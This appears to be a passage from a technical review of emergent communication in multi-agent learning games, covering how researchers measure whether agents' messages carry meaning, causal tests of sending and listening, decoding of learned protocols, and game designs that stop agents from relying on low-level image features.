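TopSim compares every pair of inputs, whereas semantic consistency only compares inputs that share a message. It is the rank correlation between the distances among inputs and the distances among their messages. It is 1 if pairs of inputs that are further apart always have messages that are further apart, and around 0 if the distances are unrelated. The distance between messages is usually the edit distance, the fewest symbols that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one message into the other. Lazaridou and colleagues adopted TopSim in 2018 from Brighton and Kirby's work on the evolution of language, and Peters and colleagues describe it as widely used in the field.

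Suppose the sender describes the four objects with two symbols, one for colour and one for shape. Any two messages then differ in as many symbols as their objects differ in properties, so TopSim is 1. Swapping the messages for the blue circle and the blue square lowers it to −0.5. Both codes give each object its own message, so both are optimal for reconstruction as well as discrimination. Even reconstruction therefore does not favour a code whose parts have stable meanings when the receiver is unrestricted.

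TopSim also has limitations. Consistently swapping symbols throughout a code does not change its TopSim, because edit distance depends only on which symbols match. The score also depends on how researchers measure distances between inputs. In *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019), learned codes for numbers had low TopSim when the distance counted mismatched attributes and much higher TopSim when it reflected how far apart the numbers were. A perfectly compositional code, built for comparison, had very low TopSim by the second measure. Communication can also be meaningful without a high TopSim since, as Ben Zion and colleagues point out, quite different captions can describe the same image.

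They propose an intermediate condition, spatial meaningfulness, which requires inputs with identical or nearly identical messages to be more alike than average. To prove that reconstruction leads to spatial meaningfulness, they replace the unrestricted receiver with one whose output changes only slowly as the message changes and whose largest error is at most a quarter of the average error of the best constant guess. Every sender that is optimal for such a receiver is spatially meaningful in reconstruction, but not necessarily in discrimination.

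### Experiments on shapes and digits

Ben Zion and colleagues tested the theory on two image datasets, Shapes and MNIST. Each Shapes image is computer-drawn and shows one object, which has one of eight shapes, one of seven colours, and a random position, size and rotation. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits. Each message had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, giving 10,000 possible messages. For both kinds of agent, they measured how often the receiver found the target among 41 candidates, where guessing would succeed 2.4% of the time. Agents trained on reconstruction picked the candidate closest to their reconstruction.

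| | Shapes, reconstruction | Shapes, discrimination | MNIST, reconstruction | MNIST, discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target found | 32% | 62% | 88% | 79% |
| TopSim | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Distinct messages | 307 | 252 | 2,524 | 402 |
| Variance within messages | 1,334 | 2,280 | 372 | 1,226 |
| The same for a random code | 2,555 | 2,794 | 1,030 | 1,785 |

The random codes use each message as often as the trained agents do but assign images to messages at random. This comparison is necessary because a code with more messages leaves less variance within each one. On MNIST, the reconstruction agents used 2,524 messages for 5,440 images, or about two images per message, and the random version of their code has a much lower variance than the random version of the discrimination agents' code.

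Reconstruction produced more consistent codes than discrimination on both datasets, as the theory predicts. On Shapes, the variance within messages was 48% below the random code for reconstruction and 18% below it for discrimination. On MNIST, the reductions were 64% and 31%. The discrimination agents' code was still clearly more consistent than random, so they did not learn anything like the opposites code. The Shapes results also show that task success has little to do with meaning, since the discrimination agents found the target about twice as often as the reconstruction agents despite their less consistent code. Reconstruction scored much higher than discrimination on TopSim for Shapes, but no higher for MNIST.

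The variance measure may favour reconstruction. Ben Zion and colleagues trained vision networks to reconstruct the images, froze them, and used them in all the agents and to measure the distances between images. Human labels provide a more independent check. On MNIST, the reconstruction agents' messages identified the digit almost perfectly and the discrimination agents' messages did much less well, although purity is easier to achieve with only two images per message. Agents trained on supervised discrimination improved most over a random code, but their training used the labels. On Shapes, reconstruction did only slightly better than discrimination, with an average purity of 57% against 50% when each message was credited with whichever of colour or shape it captured better.

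The experiments did not clearly support the theorem about similar messages. Ben Zion and colleagues divided the messages into five clusters and measured the variance within each. With reconstruction, the variance was 4% lower than in random clusters on Shapes and 7% lower on MNIST. With discrimination, it was 3% and 9% lower. The researchers suspect that the clusters were too large.

### How far the theory applies to real agents

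An unrestricted receiver can memorise any table of messages and inputs, however arbitrary. But real networks learn some functions much more easily than others, which may be why the discrimination agents grouped images better than chance. A close parallel is contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of an image and dissimilar vectors to different images, with much the same loss as the discrimination game. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) constructed an example in which two solutions have the same loss, but a simple classifier is right 100% of the time using one and 50%, the chance rate, using the other. When they restricted the network to linear functions, its loss was slightly higher, but the classifier was right 99.5% of the time. With a more flexible network,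 the loss was lower but the classifier was right only 74% of the time. The choice of architecture can therefore favour meaningful solutions when the loss does not, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The number of messages conflicts more directly with the theory. Discrimination agents should spread their inputs evenly over as many messages as possible, but on MNIST they used only 402, less than a sixth as many as the reconstruction agents. Ben Zion and colleagues do not explain this. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) offers a possible reason, which is that agents tend to send little more information than the task requires. In one of the paper's games, the sender saw an eight-bit number and the receiver already knew some of the bits. Successful senders transmitted close to the number of missing bits, although they could have sent all eight.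 This is only a partial explanation, because extra bits were useless in that game, whereas extra messages would still have helped the discrimination agents a little.

### When the largest feature is the wrong one

The definition of semantic consistency assumes that distance between inputs reflects meaning, which is a more serious limit for anyone worried about spurious features. A code that groups images by brightness is semantically consistent if equally bright images are closer together than random ones, as they usually are when distance is measured in pixels. The definition rules out arbitrary groups but still allows groups based on a property that nobody cares about.

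Reconstruction can even push agents towards such a property. Suppose each of the four objects can appear on a light or a dark background, coded as +3 and −3 because the background fills most of the picture. The total variance is now 1 + 1 + 9 = 11. With two messages, a code for colour or shape leaves a variance of 10, while a code for the background leaves 2. All three codes are equally good for discrimination, but the background code is by far the best for reconstruction.

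Research on networks that learn from images without labels suggests that this happens with real photographs. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) split small photographs into components, ordered by how much of the pixel variation each explains. A classifier trained only on the top components, which explained 90% of the variation, recognised the object in 45% of test images. One trained only on the bottom components, which explained 20%, recognised it in 55%. Networks that learn by reconstruction learn the top components first. For images without backgrounds, though, the features that help reconstruction are largely the same as those that help recognition. MNIST digits have blank backgrounds and the Shapes images contain a single object, so Ben Zion and colleagues tested reconstruction under conditions that suit it.

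*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares reconstruction with joint embedding, the family of methods that includes contrastive learning, and proves for linear networks when each is preferable. Reconstruction is the safer choice when the irrelevant features are small, and joint embedding is safer when they are large because it can ignore them under weaker conditions. Neither method learns to ignore irrelevant features from more data alone. Both need training images altered in ways that vary those features enough, so somebody has to decide beforehand which features are irrelevant.

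## Testing what a message depends on and whether the receiver uses it

Suppose designers consider brightness irrelevant and want messages to name shape. Once the agents have learned a protocol, the designers need to know whether the messages depend on shape and whether the receiver acts on them. Both questions are causal, so they can't be answered from a record of which messages accompany which images and actions. Researchers have to change one feature of the input and see whether the sender's message changes, or change the message and see whether the receiver's action changes.

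### Informative messages that nobody uses

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) defined positive signalling and positive listening broadly. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages have any statistical relation to what it observes or does. A receiver shows positive listening if at least one message makes it behave differently than a blank message would. Cope calls this condition relatively weak and adds a stricter version that accounts for the receiver's sensitivity.

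Lowe and colleagues found, in a simple game, that an agent can learn to signal even when no other agent listens. In each round, two agents each chose one of several actions, and a table of payoffs determined what each of them earned. The payoffs changed at random every round, both agents could see them, and the agents' interests only partly overlapped. Before acting, the agents took turns sending each other a symbol.

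The messages looked meaningful. Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, and found it well above the level for random messages. They then repeated the training with scrambled messages, so that each agent received a random symbol instead of the one its partner had sent. Nothing an agent sent could now affect anyone, but speaker consistency hardly changed:

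| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The last two rows explain why. Each agent normally used one network for both actions and messages. For the agent to choose actions well, the network's last hidden layer has to separate situations that call for different actions, so even an untrained message output on top of that layer tends to produce different symbols for different actions. When Lowe and colleagues gave the agents separate networks, most of the effect disappeared.

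They also changed the messages directly and measured how the partner's action probabilities responded. In 89% of two-action games and 99.9% of eight-action games, the result was within 2% of the lowest possible value, so the message made practically no difference. The lowest possible value is the logarithm of the number of messages, not 0, so the average of 1.408 for two-action games is only 0.022 above the minimum. The messages were redundant, since a classifier could predict the partner's action almost as well from the payoffs alone.

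Two easier tests can mislead. The first is to cut the channel after training and see whether the reward drops. Lowe and colleagues advise against this because a network may fail on any unfamiliar input, even if the messages it used to receive carried no information. The second is to correlate messages with the receiver's actions over many rounds. This correlation can be zero even when the receiver relies on every message. For example, a partner might always announce its action truthfully, and the receiver might always pick the best reply. If the payoffs change every round, the best reply to a given announcement changes too, so over many rounds each announcement precedes each reply equally often.

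### Replacing the message

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, measured listening in a game closer to a conversation. One agent receives a fruit and the other receives two tools, all described by lists of properties. They take turns to send one of ten symbols until one of them picks a tool, and both earn a reward if it is the better tool for that fruit. Their measure, the Message Effect, works as follows:

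1. Take one turn of a game and compute the probability of each possible next move by the receiver, given the message it actually got. A move includes both its choice and its reply.
2. Replace the message with others drawn at random from the vocabulary. Keep the receiver's own input and its memory of the conversation fixed, and average the resulting probabilities.
3. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

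In symbols, if z is the receiver's next move, m the actual message and p̃ the average over replacements, the Message Effect is

Σ_z p(z | m) · log [p(z | m) / p̃(z)]

Suppose the receiver picks the knife with probability 0.9 after the actual message and 0.5 on average after the replacements, and otherwise picks the spoon. The effect is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the message made no difference, the effect would be 0.

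Agents without memory picked the better tool 84.8% of the time when they could not communicate, because some tools are useful for most fruits. With communication, they picked it 96.9% of the time. The average effect of the fruit agent's messages on the tool agent rose from 0.13 to 5.0, and the effect in the other direction rose from 0.05 to 3.9. In 88% of games, each agent influenced the other at least once. Agents with memory communicated in both directions in 78% of games.

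The difference between these values is more informative than their size. If p̃ averaged equally over all ten symbols, the actual message would have a tenth of the weight, so the effect could not exceed log 10, about 2.3. The higher values probably arise because Bouchacourt and Baroni drew ten replacements at random, which often leaves out the actual message.

The measured effect also depends on how replacement messages are chosen. Lowe and colleagues weighted each message by how likely the sender was to send it. If a sender always uses the same symbol in a given situation, the measured effect there is zero, even if the receiver would have reacted strongly to a different symbol. Weighting all messages equally avoids this problem, but it can give the receiver messages it would never get in that situation. A large effect then shows that the receiver reacts to messages, but not that it reacts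 sensibly.

### Changing one feature of the input

A receiver can pass these tests and still act on messages about the wrong thing. To find out what the messages are about, researchers also have to intervene on the sender's side. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the environmental quantity while observing the message, and changing the message while observing the environmental quantity.

A constructed example shows why this is necessary. Each image contains a circle or a square and is either light or dark. Circles are usually light and squares usually dark, so shape and brightness agree in 90% of images. The receiver must name the shape, but the sender has learned to send A for light images and B for dark ones.

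| Image | Share of images | Message | After flipping only shape | After flipping only brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light circle | 45% | A | A | B |
| Dark circle | 5% | B | B | A |
| Light square | 5% | A | A | B |
| Dark square | 45% | B | B | A |

Researchers often test what messages convey by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a feature from the message. A probe for shape would learn to predict "circle" from A and "square" from B, and would be right 90% of the time. The message carries 1 − H(0.9) ≈ 0.53 bits about shape, out of a possible 1 bit, where H(0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits is the uncertainty that remains. This is clearly positive signalling about shape by Lowe and colleagues' definition.

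However, flipping the shape never changes the message and flipping the brightness always does, so the sender's choice depends entirely on brightness. The probe succeeds only because the two features usually occur together.

Tests of the receiver would not uncover this. The receiver answers "circle" after A and "square" after B, so swapping the message always changes its answer. Its Message Effect is log 2, about 0.69, the maximum with two equally weighted messages. It names the right shape in 90% of rounds. Its success drops to 50%, the same as guessing, if new images contain all four combinations of shape and brightness equally often, and to 10% if circles are usually dark and squares usually light.

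Real senders may depend on several features at once, in which case researchers can report how often each intervention changes the message. Changing only one feature is also hard. A square covers about 27% more area than a circle of the same width, so replacing a bright circle with such a square on a dark background raises the image's average brightness. A sender that tracks average brightness might then appear to respond to shape. Researchers can correct for this in computer-drawn scenes, but rarely in photographs. Turning photographs grey or blurring them, as Mahaut and colleagues did, changes many features together.

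### Paying the sender to have an effect

If researchers can measure influence, they can also reward it. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the combined reward

r = αe + βc

Here e is the reward from the environment, and c measures how much the sender changed the other agents' behaviour. For each other agent, c is the KL divergence between that agent's action probabilities given the actual message and its action probabilities averaged over messages the sender might have sent instead. The weights α and β set the balance between e and c.

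Jaques and colleagues tested this in two five-agent games where each agent earned reward for the apples it collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. The influence reward applied only to the choice of messages, and the agents learned their other actions from the environmental reward alone.

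Agents with the influence reward learned faster than agents with the same channel but without the reward, and they collected more reward for most of training. Their final collective reward was 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents. The standard agents had no channel, so these gaps reflect both the channel and the influence reward. In Cleanup, the best results came with α set to 0 for messages, so the senders learned from influence alone.

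Jaques and colleagues argue that influence of this kind must be useful. A receiver that learns its actions only from environmental reward can ignore messages, so it should act on them only if they help. In line with this, agents that were influenced more tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps, which suggests that receivers responded to messages selectively.

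Jaques and colleagues have weaker evidence that the messages became more meaningful. They found higher speaker consistency, but Lowe and colleagues also found this in messages with no effect. Jaques and colleagues also found a stronger link between messages and the receivers' next actions, but only in moments they had selected for high influence.

### Losses that reward signalling and listening

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to help agents that never start to communicate. If the sender's symbols are nearly random, the receiver does best to ignore them, which gives the sender no reason to improve them. Many training methods also reward randomness to encourage exploration, which makes this state harder to escape.

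They added one term to the sender's loss and another to the receiver's. The sender's term is

−λ · H(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)²

H(m) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of messages overall, and H(m | x) is their entropy once the sender's experience x is known. The first part encourages the sender to use all its symbols, and the second limits how random its messages are in any one situation. Eccles and colleagues first tried to maximise the mutual information H(m) − H(m | x) directly, but this led to poor solutions. They got better results with a target of about half the maximum entropy.

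The receiver's term is

−Σ_a |p(a | x) − p(a | x′)|

where x′ is the receiver's experience with the messages removed. It rewards the receiver for choosing actions differently because of the messages.

In the first test by Eccles and colleagues, the sender saw one handwritten digit and the receiver another, and the receiver had to give the sum. The second, Treasure Hunt, used a maze with four tunnels and a treasure at the bottom of one. One agent could easily find the treasure but never reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search for it. They trained 50 pairs in each condition and counted a run as good if its reward was clearly above what agents could earn without communicating.

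| Training | Good runs, digits | Good runs, Treasure Hunt | Average reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0% | 28% | 12.5 |
| With listening term | 88% | 64% | 13.9 |
| With signalling term | 98% | 84% | 14.2 |
| With both | 100% | 94% | 15.1 |

They also tried an influence reward for the sender, but none of the 50 runs on digits succeeded, and it did not significantly improve the reward in Treasure Hunt. They argue that the digits runs failed because, with a fixed receiver, the most influential message does not depend on the digit the sender sees. A sender could earn the influence reward by sending the same influential symbol every time. The listening term avoids this because it trains the receiver to react, which gives the sender a reason to send something useful.

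Eccles and colleagues then checked what the agents had learned by overriding the channel. In a typical successful run, when the sender used one particular symbol, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. When the researchers transmitted this symbol constantly, the receiver reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, instead of 101. The receiver was therefore responding to the symbol as its apparent meaning would predict.

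The same run also shows the limits of the method, because the sender reported only whether the rightmost tunnel held treasure and left its partner to search the other three. Eccles and colleagues point out that most behaviour that maximises their two terms does not lead to high reward. They intended the terms only to get communication started, and the task reward would then have to shape it.

### Why these rewards do not choose the feature

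In the example with shapes, the brightness code and a code that names shape both use two messages equally often, and the image fully determines the message, so each message carries 1 bit about the image. The signalling term is therefore the same for both codes. The listening term is also the same, because the receiver is equally certain after either kind of message. Likewise, an influence reward depends only on how much the receiver's behaviour changes. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) extends the signalling term to continuous messages, but the extended term still rewards dependence on the sender's experience in general and not on any particular feature.

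The task reward favours shape in this example, since a shape code would win every round and the brightness code wins 90%. But agents may settle on brightness first if it is easier to detect, and then gain little by switching. In a discrimination game where either feature separates the candidates, shape has no advantage in task reward. An influence reward might also make a brightness code harder to abandon, because the receiver already responds to it and any change would temporarily reduce the sender's influence.

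Designers can change the training data to favour shape over brightness. They can pair each training image with a counterfactual copy that has the other shape and the same brightness. A sender that names brightness gives both images the same message, so the receiver can be right about only one of them. Agents using a brightness code would then win 50% of rounds, while agents using a shape code would still win them all. Designers can also flip only the brightness and penalise the sender if its message changes. This makes messages invariant to brightness, but the sender still needs an incentive to name shape rather than some third feature.

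The experiments with influence rewards and with signalling and listening terms did neither. The 2018 game by Lazaridou and colleagues, which balanced colours and shapes, and the experiment by Dessì and colleagues with altered photographs came closer, but neither used exact counterfactual pairs.

### Decoding a finished protocol

Other researchers try to translate the code after training, without changing the training itself. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, look for the best one-to-one dictionary between agents' symbols and human concepts. They count how often each symbol appears in messages about each concept, then use a standard matching algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total count. The score is 1 if every symbol has exactly one concept and every concept has exactly one symbol.

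They applied this to a game in which the sender describes a whole set of targets, such as all red triangles. In one version with 50 concepts, agents classified 92% of candidates correctly and the matching score was 0.73. When descriptions could combine up to four concepts, the same kind of agents still classified 77% correctly, but the score fell to 0.23. The method also shows that most of the lost score in the second case came from symbols that stood for several concepts.

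The dictionary can only contain concepts that people listed. In the example with shapes, A appears with 90% of circles and B with 90% of squares. If the list contained only "circle" and "square", the method would translate A as "circle" with a score of 0.9. If the list also contained "light" and "dark", the method would choose those instead, because they match the messages every time.

Automated Semantic Rules Detection, a 2026 method by Vanderplaetse and colleagues, can find rules that involve several symbols. It groups images by an attribute, such as the first shape, and looks for positions in the message where every image in a group gets the same symbol. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same across all groups, since they convey nothing. Vanderplaetse and colleagues also supply "hyperattributes", such as whether both shapes are filled.

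They tested the method on drawings of two shapes in one of four spatial relationships. In one set of agents, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed. The other three sometimes identified the shapes and sometimes conveyed only that both were filled. No rule involved the spatial relationship, which revealed a gap in what the agents communicated. On photographs, the agents found the target about 95% of the time, but the rules were much harder to use. For one sender, each rule linked a long combination of symbols to a single value, such as "skateboarding".

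The method requires the same symbol throughout a group, which seems to protect it well against partial correlations. In the constructed example, circles get both A and B, so it should find no rule for shape. For the drawings, however, Vanderplaetse and colleagues first discarded any message that made up less than 15% of a sender's messages for the same combination of attributes. If shape were the only listed attribute, this step would remove the 10% of circles that get message B, and the method would then produce the rule that A means "circle" without exception.

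In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated agents' messages into full English sentences without a list of concepts or example translations. They trained the agents to pick one photograph out of ten using messages of six symbols. They then further trained an English language model on the agents' messages and a separate collection of image captions, and had it translate back and forth between the two until the results became consistent.

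The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2, depending on the game, on BLEU, which measures overlap with human captions on a scale from 0 to 100. Translations of untrained agents' messages scored 0.07. A similar system that translated Chinese captions into English scored 5.65, although it had fewer captions to learn from. On CLIP score, which measures how well a text fits an image, the best translations reached 0.19, compared with 0.15 for translations of untrained agents' messages and 0.29 for human captions. The best translations were therefore less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to the human one.

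An English translation can be more specific than the original message. One translation described the main objects in a photograph and then added "and a mouse", though the photograph did not show one. Levy and colleagues attribute such additions to the captions the model had learned from, which were all of similar length.

Their results also show that messages can get a good translation score even if they depend on spurious features. In the hardest game, all ten photographs showed the same kind of object, and the agents used only 56% of the available symbols. Levy and colleagues suspect that these agents relied on low-level features such as angle, background and object size. Yet the translations from this game scored 7.4 on BLEU, better than the 6.9 for a game with random distractors. Captions usually name objects, so a translator trained on them is likely to translate a message about a background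 as the name of an object that often appears in front of it.

None of these decoding methods changes a feature of the input to see whether the message changes too, so their output is best treated as a hypothesis to test by intervention. If a message means "circle", it should change when the circle becomes a square and nothing else changes.

### Coordinating without a shared interpretation

Even a correct translation of one agent's messages may not apply to its partner's. Bouchacourt and Baroni expected their agents to develop a common code, because both learned to play with fruits and with tools. But when they had an agent play with a copy of itself, success fell to 67%, well below the level of agents that could not communicate. They also trained a classifier to identify the fruit and tools from conversations in which agent A had the fruit and agent B the tools. When the agents swapped roles,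 the classifier did no better than a guess based on how common each object was. Each agent evidently used its own code, which its partner had learned to understand.

The same was true of the pairs in Kondylidis and colleagues' signalling game that earned full reward with a different code in each direction. These pairs would pass causal tests, because the signal depends on the state, the receiver's action depends on the signal, and the action is the right one. The error appears when an agent tries to learn about the task from its partner's success. Suppose an agent sends a signal for red and would itself open a switch on receiving that signal. If its partner closes the switch and the pair earns a reward, the agent will wrongly conclude that opening the switch is right for red. Kondylidis and colleagues are concerned that the same could happen between people and machines, which perceive the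 world very differently.

Groups of three agents that all play with each other almost always avoid such misunderstandings, but a larger group is not enough by itself. When two of the three agents never played each other, the group earned full reward, but the receiver's action matched the sender's own choice only half the time. Ten thousand episodes after those two started playing together, the average reward was still only 0.71. Four agents split into two pairs, each agent playing only with members of the other pair, had the same problem. These agents were simple tables of scores with two states and two actions, but further tests with three states and three actions supported the same conditions for avoiding misunderstandings. For larger populations, Kondylidis and colleagues suggest forming a team of three agents that have all learned to coordinate with each other, then using success with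 any one of them to test whether a newcomer shares their code.

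## Changing the game so that low-level features stop working

An intervention can reveal that a sender describes brightness when its designers wanted shape, but it doesn't change the code. Designers can change it by altering the training game so that messages about brightness no longer help the receiver. In most discrimination games, both agents see the same picture of the target, so the sender can identify the target by any measurable property of its pixels. If the receiver's copy has a brightness unrelated to that of the sender's copy, a message about brightness gives the receiver no information about which candidate is the target.

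Suppose there are two candidates, each a circle or a square and each light or dark, with all combinations equally common. When both agents see identical pictures, a code for shape and a code for brightness each win 75% of rounds. If the designers randomize brightness separately for each agent, the shape code still wins 75%, but the brightness code wins only 50%, the same as guessing. If the two copies of the target still match in brightness 80% of the time, the brightness code wins 65% of rounds, so agents can still do better than guessing by using it.

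### Moving the object or changing the light

Rodríguez Luna, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, tested this with drawings of a single object, which had one of three shapes, three colours, two sizes and nine positions. The receiver had to pick the target from among three distractors. In one version, the receiver's copy of the target had the object in a different position, and in another it had a different overall brightness. The researchers then trained classifiers to read each property from the messages:

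| Receiver's copy of the target | Success | Shape | Colour | Size | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 99% | 56% | 84% | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| Different position | 91% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Different brightness | 99% | 54% | 82% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Guessing | 25% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

With identical copies, the messages conveyed position almost perfectly and shape poorly. Moving the object removed position from the messages entirely, and they conveyed the other three properties better. Changing the brightness had no such effect, because each change blocks only the property it varies, and position still identified the target.

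The messages about shape and colour did not generalise well. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues retrained the agents without red triangles, blue squares and green circles, then tested them on those objects. Success was 60% for agents trained on identical copies but only 33% for those trained with different positions. This is probably because a code for position works for any object, while describing a new object by shape and colour requires combining familiar properties in new ways.

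In another version of the game, both agents saw identical pictures, and some shapes were more common than others and tended to have particular colours. The classifiers then identified the shape 80% of the time, although the messages still conveyed position. Some of this improvement may be illusory, since a classifier can partly infer the shape from the colour when the two are correlated.

Later researchers routinely showed the sender and receiver different examples of the same thing as a precaution. In *Emergent Communication with Attention*, Ri, Ueda and Naradowsky (2023) trained agents to communicate about pairs of clothing items, such as a T-shirt and a sneaker. The sender and receiver saw different examples of the same items in different places. All the agents were trained this way, so the experiment doesn't show how much the precaution helped.

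### Codes that behave like hashes

Photographs contain many more low-level details that can identify an image. In *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, Mihai and Hare (2019) studied this problem with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The receiver had to find the target among 127 distractors, using a message of up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 100.

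A hash identifies an image without describing it. For example, a sender could compare the brightness of several pairs of patches and report which patch in each pair is brighter. A person who decoded this message would still not know whether the image showed a car. If the comparisons were independent and each had two equally likely outcomes, 14 of them would distinguish the target from all 127 distractors in 99% of rounds. The messages had room for more than twice as many comparisons.

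The receiver can pick the right picture from either a hash or a description, so Mihai and Hare also checked which other pictures ranked highly. They ranked all 128 candidates by the receiver's scores for how well each matched the message, and counted how many of the top five belonged to the target's class. If the message conveys that the target is a car, other cars should also rank highly, and the ideal count is 5. They put the count for a pure hash at about 1, since only the target would match. However, about a tenth of the other candidates share the target's class, so chance should raise that count to about 1.4.

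They compared three image encoders, the part of each agent that turns pixels into features. With an encoder pretrained to classify labelled photographs, the score was 1.84 and the agents picked the right image in 88% of rounds. With fixed random weights, the figures were 1.66 and 95%, and with an encoder trained only on the game, they were 1.53 and 89%. By this measure, the encoder trained only on the game was barely better than a pure hash. Even with the pretrained encoder, most of the alternatives that the receiver ranked highly belonged to other classes. The random encoder's success shows that agents can play this game very well without learning to recognise anything.

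These figures came from one trained model of each kind. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, an extension of the work, reported similar averages over seven runs (1.86, 1.69 and 1.50), though agents with the learned encoder now succeeded in 94% of rounds.

### Noise, rotation and a second task

The extended experiments also tested several changes to the game. The last three rows of the table include an extra task, in which one agent had to work out how far the sender's picture had been rotated.

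| Game | Success, learned encoder | Same class in top five, learned | Success, pretrained encoder | Same class in top five, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical images | 94% | 1.50 | 90% | 1.86 |
| Noise in sender's image | 94% | 1.51 | 89% | 1.86 |
| Sender's image rotated | 92% | 1.59 | 80% | 2.03 |
| Both images altered independently | 72% | 2.00 | 48% | 2.14 |
| Noise and rotation, receiver predicts rotation | 58% | 1.85 | – | – |
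| Noise and rotation, sender predicts rotation | 72% | 2.05 | – | – |
| Both images altered, sender predicts rotation | 53% | 2.22 | – | – |

Noise barely changed the class score. It averaged zero, so it would hardly affect a code based on the average brightness of large patches. Rotation helped slightly, but a quarter turn leaves the overall brightness and colours unchanged. The sender could also learn to reverse these changes, because the receiver still saw the original image. When both agents saw independently cropped and recoloured versions, neither had the original. The learned encoder then reached a score of 2.00, higher than the pretrained encoder's score when both agents saw identical images.

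Mihai and Hare chose the rotation task because an agent usually needs to recognise an object to know which way up it should be. In the 2019 experiments, when the receiver predicted the rotation, the learned encoder's score rose from 1.53 to 1.84, but success in the game fell from 89% to 64%. When the sender predicted it, the score rose to 2.05 and success fell to 69%. The two tasks conflict because hash-like features are good for picking out one image, while predicting rotation requires more structured features.

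We should also expect some loss of accuracy when a short message has to convey both the class and the details that single out one image. A message that conveyed only the class would lead the receiver to the target in just 7% of rounds. All the agents did far better, so their messages must have contained other information. This could have been something meaningful, such as an object's colour or pose, or a hash that was harder to disrupt. The class score can't distinguish between the two.

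The drop in accuracy also depends on the training method. In one version of the game with rotation prediction, the researchers first trained the encoder on altered images without labels, then kept training it during the game. Success was 84%, compared with 72% for an encoder trained only on the game, and the class score was also higher (2.19 versus 2.05).

### Two views of every photograph

Dessì and colleagues used independently altered images on a larger scale, with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories and a vocabulary of 2,048 symbols. The random cropping, recolouring and blurring that reduced success on pure noise to chance also made the agents less accurate on photographs. For agents with separate vision networks, the results were:

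| Test | Trained on identical images | Trained on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories | 91.2% | 81.5% |
| New categories | 90.8% | 72.0% |
| Familiar categories, altered images | 1.9% | 65.6% |
| New categories, altered images | 2.0% | 54.4% |

The more opaque code therefore worked better on new categories, as long as both agents saw the same pixels. This makes sense, because a code that identifies an image by its pixels works whatever the image shows. Success on new categories is poor evidence that messages describe objects. When the agents saw different versions of an image, as two robots in different places would, the code learned from identical images was almost useless.

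Dessì and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the features from the agents' vision networks to test what the networks had learned. It identified the category of 59.0% of photographs when the agents had trained on altered images, but fewer than 5% when they had trained on identical ones. SimCLR, a popular method for learning from unlabelled images, reached 60.6% in their tests, so the game with altered images taught the networks a lot about objects.

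People can partly guess what the resulting symbols mean. The sender used one symbol mostly for birds on branches, another for dogs indoors, and others for glowing objects in the dark or man-made things with simple flat shapes. These categories often include the setting as well as the object. Cropping, recolouring and blurring don't reliably separate a dog from the room around it, so both agents can still use the room to identify the picture. Dessì and colleagues did not test whether people could understand the symbols well enough to work with the agents.

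### Describing sets instead of single pictures

Another way to make incidental details useless is to have the sender describe many images at once. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, compared three games. In the first, the agents communicated about a single image. In the second, the targets were several examples of one concept, such as red triangles, and both agents saw the same examples. In the third, the two agents saw different examples of the concept. The receiver decided separately for each image whether it was a target, so random guessing would be right half the time.

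Random details rarely distinguish one set from another. If images are light or dark at random, brightness separates a single target from a single distractor half the time. With ten targets and ten distractors, the chance that all the targets are light and all the distractors dark, or the reverse, is about 1 in 524,000.

Mu and Goodman used drawings of shapes, with concepts such as "blue or rectangle", and photographs of birds, with species as the concepts. They measured how well messages matched concepts on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match:

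| Data | Game | Accuracy, familiar concepts | Accuracy, new concepts | Match with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Single image | 97% | 98% | 0.04 |
| Shapes | Shared set | 92% | 87% | 0.59 |
| Shapes | Separate sets | 88% | 75% | 0.66 |
| Birds | Single image | 93% | 89% | 0.05 |
| Birds | Shared set | 89% | 78% | 0.17 |
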